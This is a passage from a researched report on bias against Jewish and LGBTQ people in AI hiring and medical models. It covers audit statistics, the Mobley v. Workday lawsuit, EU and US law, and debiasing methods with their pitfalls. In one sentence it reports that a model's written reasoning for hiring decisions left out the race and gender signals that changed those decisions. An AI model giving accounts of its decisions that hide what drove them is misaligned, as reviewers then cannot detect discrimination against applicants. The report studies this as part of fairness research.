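A single rejection is almost no evidence of bias. If an employer interviews 20% of other applicants and 17% of synagogue volunteers, it rejects 83 of every 100 volunteers, but it would have rejected 80 of them without the bias. Even someone who knew these figures could conclude only that a volunteer's rejection had about a 4% chance of being due to the bias.

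Detecting a small gap from employers' records takes thousands of cases. With selection rates of 50% and 47%, the number needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.47 × 0.53) ÷ (0.50 − 0.47)² ≈ 4,350

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (the test's power). Halving the gap would roughly quadruple the number.

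Few employers could reach that number for Jewish applicants. Positions in the pymetrics data received an average of 2,404 applications each. If one applicant in 50 were Jewish, a position would have about 48 Jewish applicants, and the margin of error on their selection rate would be about 14 percentage points. Only 40% of applicants in the data reported their race. If the same share reported their religion, an auditor could identify about 19 of the 48.

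Combining many positions gives larger samples but can hide gaps in individual ones. Under American guidance, a gap is generally grounds for investigation if it is statistically significant and one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. Across all pymetrics positions, the rates were 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data failed the test for Black applicants. A gap between 47% and 50% would pass the four-fifths test anyway, however many people it affected, because the ratio is 0.94.

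Bommasani and colleagues list gender, race and country as the demographic details for pymetrics, but not religion or sexual orientation. In *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (2021), Tomasev, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind point out that most methods for measuring fairness assume that someone has recorded the relevant characteristic. Asking people about their sexual orientation and gender identity would not fully solve this, because some may not have settled on a label or may use different labels in different settings.

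Collecting the information is also dangerous because a leaked record can expose someone as gay to a hostile family or employer, or to the police in a country that punishes homosexuality. Many Jewish people also have historical reasons to distrust lists of Jews.

Inferring people's identity carries the same danger as asking for it. Tomasev and colleagues describe a 2017 attempt to predict sexual orientation from 35,326 photographs of faces. Other researchers have challenged its methods, but a more accurate system would be more dangerous, because a government could use it to find gay people.

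Wrong guesses also weaken an audit. If only 60% of the people an auditor labels Jewish are Jewish, a real gap of 3 points appears to be about 1.8 points. The auditor would then need about 12,000 people in each group, instead of 4,350, to detect it.

With fictitious applications, the researcher knows what each CV signals, and no real person has to disclose anything. Some of the 83,000 applications in the economists' study listed an LGBTQ club or gender-neutral pronouns. This method can test real employers, but it does not show whether a person or a program rejected a CV.

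### Experiments, allegations and documented cases

To document harm to a particular person, an investigator would need the model's output, evidence that the person's identity affected it, and evidence that the decision would otherwise have been different. Experiments with invented people provide evidence that identity affects a model's output in medical and hiring decisions. Wilson and colleagues add evidence that reviewers follow biased advice, but their candidates were also invented.

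Bommasani and colleagues used pymetrics data on real applicants to estimate how many more applications the software would have recommended if it had recommended those from Black and Asian people at the same rate as those from the most successful group for each affected position. They estimate another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people. These figures cover only recommendations, because the researchers did not know whom employers went on to hire. They also lacked the information to make the same calculation for Jewish or LGBTQ applicants.

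Tomasev and colleagues report that queer writers and video makers in countries with censorship laws have complained of losing income because of restrictions on their content. The complaints concern real losses but do not establish that a language model made or influenced the decisions to restrict their content. None of these sources identifies a Jewish or LGBTQ person who lost a job or treatment because of a model's recommendation. That absence is only weak evidence that such harm is rare, since neither the applicant nor the employer would normally have the records to prove it.

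### What American law lets an applicant challenge

American employment law recognizes both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as religion. Disparate impact occurs when a rule or test appears neutral but rejects one group more often without adequate justification. An applicant claiming disparate impact does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate, so this claim is more practical against a computer program. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, religion and sex, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination.

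The main test of these rules is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleged that companies using its platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. Workday argues that its customers make the decisions. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be liable as an agent of employers who had delegated screening to it.

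In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the disputed claims to continue. One alleges that the software can infer disability from indirect signs, such as gaps in employment. The judge did not rule on whether this argument was strong enough, because Workday had objected only to the late addition of the claim, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. A similar argument could apply to a synagogue or a Pride network listed on a CV. Workday denies wrongdoing and said, in a statement quoted by Sellers, that its technology looks only at job qualifications and not at protected traits. However, the wording of a CV can still reveal those traits.

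Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge not to let the applicants sue as a group, and to break up an age-discrimination group that more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI features scored most of those people. It also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. According to Workday, the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data the applicants had obtained did not include it. Missing records can therefore obstruct even a claim about age, which employers can find out far more easily than sexual orientation.

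The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, and the court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. The proposed groups cover race, sex, age and disability, but not religion. A ruling against Workday could make it easier for Jewish or gay applicants to sue a software company, but it would not establish that Workday's software harmed them.

Federal policy has become less favourable to disparate-impact claims. President Trump's Executive Order 14281, issued in 2025, put the whole theory under scrutiny, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the order's effect on employment policy remained unclear. An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, and private lawsuits such as Mobley's do not need a federal agency to bring them. But if agencies pursued fewer of these cases, more of them would be left to applicants, who have the least access to the data.

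New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias and the results are public. The required figures cover sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool can pass without any test for bias based on religion or sexual orientation. Bommasani and colleagues add that employers have wide discretion over whether the law applies to them. The city's guidance also appears to let auditors combine data from different employers, which can hide bias in particular jobs.

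### What European law adds

The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The main duties for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published that July postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but a private employer could keep using an older, unmodified system without these duties ever applying to it.

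The amendment also makes it easier to test for bias using sensitive data, which includes religion and sexual orientation. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a company may use this data only when strictly necessary, meaning that synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough. The company must also secure the data, limit its reuse and delete it after correcting the bias. The new rule does not require such tests, and applicants may still prefer not to disclose the information.

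Article 86 of the Act would give Adam a right to an explanation. It covers people who believe that a decision based on a high-risk system's output has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

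It is unclear whether applicants can use this right yet, because the postponement covers the chapter that defines high-risk systems, while Article 86 depends on that definition but is in a later chapter. Even when the right applies, an explanation may not reveal discrimination. Adam might learn that the program ranked him 61st and that the recruiter looked only at the top 50. To find out whether the mention of his synagogue affected the ranking, he would need the employer to rerun his CV with a church in its place.

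## Methods for reducing the bias, and what each leaves in place

Developers can try to reduce bias by training a model further, adding instructions to its prompt, or changing its internal activity while it runs. Employers and hospitals can also remove signs of identity from the text they give the model. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on small open models and rarely reported separate results for Jewish people. Several of the methods lowered a bias score, but part of the drop often came from something other than less bias, such as the model declining to answer more questions.

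### Further training on writing about LGBTQ people

Felkner and colleagues, who created WinoQueer, also tested a remedy. They collected 118,894 news articles on LGBTQ topics and 4.3 million tweets from 2015 to 2022, about 4.1 million sentences of each. They trained one copy of each of 16 models on the news and another on the tweets. Training on the news lowered the models' stereotype scores by 8.07 points on average, and training on the tweets lowered them by 12.60.

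These averages use the scores the researchers published before correcting their evaluation code. The correction changed the starting scores of the five GPT-2, BLOOM and OPT models but not those of the other 11. Among those 11, the average drop was 10.3 points for news and 15.2 for tweets, so the benefit does not depend on the faulty figures.

Felkner and colleagues believe the tweets worked better than news reports because they came directly from the community. But the researchers selected tweets by topic, not by author, using the bill numbers of anti-trans legislation and hashtags such as #TransRightsAreHumanRights. Many of the hashtags came from campaigns against those bills, so the tweets may have worked better because they were more supportive.

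Training helped most with stereotypes about LGBTQ people as a whole and much less with those about nonbinary and asexual people. Training on the tweets slightly raised the average bias score for nonbinary people. The researchers suggest labelling the training text by group and balancing it, which they had not done.

Some scores fell below 50. One BERT model went from 74.49 to 41.05 after training on tweets, which means it gave the higher probability to the sentence about straight or cisgender people more often than not. The researchers leave open what such a score means, since many of the statements would be offensive about anyone, while others carry little weight when the target is straight. They warn that a low score does not show that a model has no stereotypes. The published average counts this model's whole 33-point drop as an improvement, although its score ended only 15.5 points closer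 to 50.

Overshooting matters even more in the German version of the experiment. Morch and Braun trained eight models on articles from *taz*, a left-leaning newspaper, and 2,208 posts from queer-friendly sites on the social network Mastodon. The average score fell by 1.3 points on the translated pairs and 9.6 on the pairs from their German survey. The table shows the original scores with the published changes added.

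| Model | Translated, before | Translated, after | Survey, before | Survey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German BERT | 56.4 | 59.4 | 83.0 | 70.3 |
| Multilingual BERT | 58.4 | 50.9 | 56.3 | 55.8 |
| GPT-2 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 64.1 | 42.1 |
| BLOOM-560m | 44.8 | 26.3 | 56.1 | 35.7 |
| OPT-350m | 47.6 | 46.6 | 53.5 | 46.8 |
| XLM-CLM | 45.8 | 44.7 | 62.0 | 38.8 |
| XLM-MLM | 51.6 | 68.8 | 45.0 | 39.6 |
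| XLM-RoBERTa | 48.9 | 46.1 | 30.2 | 44.4 |
| Average distance from 50 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 9.8 |

On the translated pairs, the models ended nearly twice as far from 50 as they started, even though the average score hardly changed. On the survey pairs, the average distance from 50 shrank by less than 3 points, even though the average score fell by 9.6. XLM-RoBERTa was the only model whose score rose on those pairs, and it moved closer to 50. Scores for single groups changed much more. For example, OPT's score for asexual people on the survey pairs rose from 9.8 to 84.0. The training seems to have shifted many associations unpredictably, with only a weak overall tendency to reduce stereotypes.

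Neither study trained a model on writing by or about Jewish people.

### Training against one kind of bias

A developer might hope that training a model against sexism also makes it fairer to gay or Jewish people. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) tested this on three chat models in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, using BBQ. BBQ includes questions that can't be answered from the information given, such as which of two teachers, a man and a woman, is good at teaching preschool children. Each of these questions also has a longer version with facts that determine the answer.

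The researchers turned 3,847 questions about men and women into 7,694 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. They trained the models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the correct answer more probable relative to the incorrect one than it was in the original model. They then tested the models on questions about other groups. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the questions without enough evidence.

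| Subject | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women (new questions) | 88.6 → 99.4 | 69.6 → 89.4 | 99.4 → 100 |
| Transgender people | 89.0 → 93.5 | 66.4 → 70.4 | 96.3 → 97.0 |
| Sexual orientation | 92.4 → 92.3 | 73.4 → 67.8 | 94.4 → 94.2 |
| Religion | 88.1 → 89.0 | 74.8 → 77.2 | 87.3 → 90.2 |
| Physical appearance | 88.8 → 77.8 | 57.6 → 43.3 | 88.1 → 85.7 |

Two of Qwen's starting figures, for transgender people and sexual orientation, are recalculated from the study's other results because the published figures (83.33 and 96.30) contradict its totals. The published figures would also falsely show a 2-point drop in Qwen's accuracy on sexual orientation.

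Accuracy on questions about physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. Accuracy on sexual orientation fell significantly only in Llama, which answered about 25 fewer of 432 questions correctly. Llama also got worse on disability. Accuracy on religion did not fall in any model, but the study has no separate result for Jews.

A wrong answer to one of these questions means the model named a person when it should have declined to. Paraschou and colleagues do not report which person it named, so Llama's drop in accuracy shows more guessing, but not necessarily more prejudice against gay people. When the text did contain the answer, Llama's accuracy on sexual orientation rose from 86.1% to 98.6%. Both changes would follow if the training had made Llama more likely to name someone on subjects the training had not covered. Reporting only overall accuracy on sexual orientation, which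 rose from 79.6% to 83.2%, would have hidden the drop.

### Instructions and examples in the prompt

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the easiest remedy, and it can be used on commercial models whose parameters outsiders can't change. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) tested whether instructions still help when the prompt does not name a group. They replaced the group names in BBQ questions with typical characteristics, so that "Person A prays namaz" indicates that the person is Muslim. Of 140 possible clues, they kept the 60 that people reliably connected with the intended group. The clues cover age, gender, region, religion, wealth and caste.

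For questions without enough evidence, the score is:

bias score = share of questions where the model names a person × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

If a model names a person in 40 of 100 questions and 30 of those answers fit the stereotype, the score is 0.40 × (2 × 0.75 − 1), or 0.20. A score of 0 means either that the model always declined to name a person or that half of the answers naming one fit the stereotype.

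The eight open models scored an average of 0.05 when the question named the group and 0.31 when it gave only a characteristic, a gap that Vedula and colleagues report as 0.25. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes narrowed the gap to 0.10, and giving them five worked examples narrowed it to 0.04. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the average score on questions that gave only a characteristic to 0.13, about as much as the instruction did, but slightly raised that score for Phi-4-mini.

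Caste bias was an exception to these averages, remaining at 0.23 even with examples, and at 0.56 in Llama 3.3 70B, the model that examples helped least. Unlike the other models, the three commercial models showed little or no increase in bias when characteristics replaced group names. Claude 4.5 Haiku's score rose only from 0.02 to 0.10, while the scores of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell slightly. GPT-5-mini did guess far more often, correctly declining to answer 42% of the time instead of 89%, but its guesses were not strongly biased towards stereotypes.

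The instruction also told models to answer "Unknown" when the text was ambiguous, which is the correct answer to every question in this part of the test. The models probably learned the same rule from the worked examples. With the examples, the open models named a person in 11% of the ambiguous questions, down from 73%. Dividing the average scores by these rates suggests that, when the models named a person, about 71% of their answers fitted the stereotype without the examples and about 77% with them. This calculation is rough, and caste questions account for many of the answers that still named a person, but it suggests that the models mainly learned from the examples to decline to name anyone.

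The test provides little evidence about this report's two groups. Its only clue that someone is Jewish is that they celebrate Hanukkah, and it does not cover sexual orientation.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that instructions also become less reliable in more realistic tasks. The study tested four warnings against discrimination in a simulated hiring task. In a simple version, the warnings kept racial and gender differences in interview rates close to zero. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, Mistral Small 24B's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points despite the same warnings. Removing the company's statements about diversity did not eliminate the preference in the commercial models.

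Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the bias. Changing the race or gender signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs, and its written reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

Another approach is to ask the model to check its own answer. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) had ChatGPT-4o sort words between "Sara" and "John", and it gave Sara the words about home and John the words about careers. When Hills asked "could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list. Hills repeated the exchange more than ten times with similar results, but did not measure whether later decisions became fairer. The question may lead the model to find fault with any answer, including a fair one. An automated hiring program would also need a rule for what to do when the model replies that it might be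 wrong.

### Editing a group's representation inside the model

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A concept such as gender often corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of activations. A researcher can find the direction by averaging the activations separately for text about men and text about women, then subtracting one average from the other.

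Karvonen and Marks used this method to reduce bias while a model was running:

new activations = old activations − (position along the direction − midpoint between the two groups) × direction

Suppose CVs from white applicants average 4 along the race direction and those from Black applicants average 2. The midpoint is 3, so the edit moves both a CV at 4.2 and a CV at 1.9 to 3, leaving the rest of their activations unchanged. The researchers made this edit for race and gender at every layer and every token.

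In the same realistic hiring task where the warnings had failed, the edit reduced differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1. After the edit, two of the four models scored less than half a point lower on a general knowledge test, though Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%, so the models were not simply rejecting nearly everyone.

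The method requires access to the model's internal activity, so an employer using a commercial service can't apply it unless the provider offers it. Karvonen and Marks tested it only for bias between Black and white candidates and between men and women. A direction for "Jewish" or "gay" might be harder to isolate. For example, one calculated from text about synagogues could capture religious observance and miss secular Jews.

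Researchers have tried a related method on questions about religion and sexual orientation. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) removed a direction that separates stereotyped from non-stereotyped answers, rather than one that represents a group. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) also built directions for eight of BBQ's nine categories, but omitted sexual orientation because its 864 questions were too few to split into training and test sets. Neither experiment shows what would happen if a hiring model could no longer distinguish Jewish from non-Jewish applicants, or gay from straight ones.

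### Removing identity from the input

An employer could instead delete identifying details before the model receives a CV, but removing names leaves other clues. Karvonen and Marks took CVs without names and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from a college where most students are white (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favoured the candidates linked to the Black colleges. The colleges also differ in other ways, such as prestige, but editing the race direction greatly reduced the preference, so the models were probably responding at least partly to race.

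Weak clues can also add up. Suppose that 2% of applicants are Jewish and that a CV contains three clues, such as a language, a neighbourhood and a former school, each five times as common among Jewish applicants. If the clues are independent, the odds are:

0.02 ÷ 0.98 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 2.55

This corresponds to a 72% chance that the applicant is Jewish, although any one of the clues alone would suggest only a 9% chance.

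Some details that suggest an applicant is LGBTQ or Jewish are also qualifications. An employer can change "treasurer of a synagogue" to "treasurer of a charity" and keep the evidence of financial experience, but can't disguise a rabbi's work or a researcher's studies of gay men's health without hiding what they did. Deleting every line that contains a listed word would repeat the mistake of the crude filters that removed ordinary LGBTQ writing from training data. Removing such details may matter even more in medicine, because they can affect which cancer screening a patient needs.

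Partial removal could make the bias worse. In *ImplicitBBQ*, the open models were more cautious when a question named the group than when it only hinted at it. Deleting "Jewish" but leaving "celebrates Hanukkah" might therefore remove the word that prompts the model to be careful while keeping the stereotype. The increase in bias with hints was fairly small for religion, where the average score was 0.11, and the study has no separate result for Jews.

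Before relying on CVs with identity details deleted, an employer could ask a second model to guess those details. If its guesses were much better than chance, the screening model could probably infer them too. The employer would still need to store the deleted details separately to check whether different groups of applicants had similar results.

### Telling a reduced bias from a lower score

The BBQ formula multiplies how often a model answers by how far its answers lean towards stereotypes, so the score can fall when the model answers less often, even if its answers lean just as far. Li and colleagues examined this in five chat models. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B before and after they removed the direction linked to stereotyped answers. The second row is calculated from the other figures.

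| Measure | Sexual orientation, before | After | Religion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions answered | 83.6% | 54.6% | 84.5% | 48.5% |
| Answers that fit the stereotype | 55.4% | 52.9% | 54.4% | 57.4% |
| Bias score, ambiguous questions | 0.090 | 0.032 | 0.075 | 0.072 |
| Bias score, text contains the answer | 0.056 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.075 |

For sexual orientation, the model's answers leaned less toward the stereotype, but slightly more than half of the drop in its score came from answering fewer questions. That change alone, with the same lean as before, would have lowered the score to 0.059. For religion, the score on ambiguous questions barely changed because the model answered far fewer questions but its answers fitted the stereotype more often, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

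The edited model declined to answer questions even when the text contained the answer, though declining is right when it doesn't. In a smaller test on religion, 83.2% of its responses to questions the text did answer changed to "unknown", and its accuracy fell from 48.4% to 8.4%. A model that declines this often would be useless for most work, even with a low bias score.

The problem depends on the model. In only 17% of 99 combinations of settings did answering less often account for more than half of the change. In Llama 3.2 3B, the same method reduced the lean in all six categories tested, and the model answered about as often as before. Li and colleagues also designed a direction that avoids changing the answer rate. It worked well in Qwen2.5-7B but made the lean slightly worse in Llama 3.2 3B. They recommend publishing the answer rate with every bias score.

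Hiring tests need a similar check. Suppose a program selects for interviews 20% of applicants who volunteer at a church and 17% of equally qualified applicants who volunteer at a synagogue. After a developer applies a remedy, the program selects only 5% and 4.25%. The gap has shrunk from 3 percentage points to 0.75, but a synagogue volunteer is still 15% less likely than a church volunteer to get an interview.
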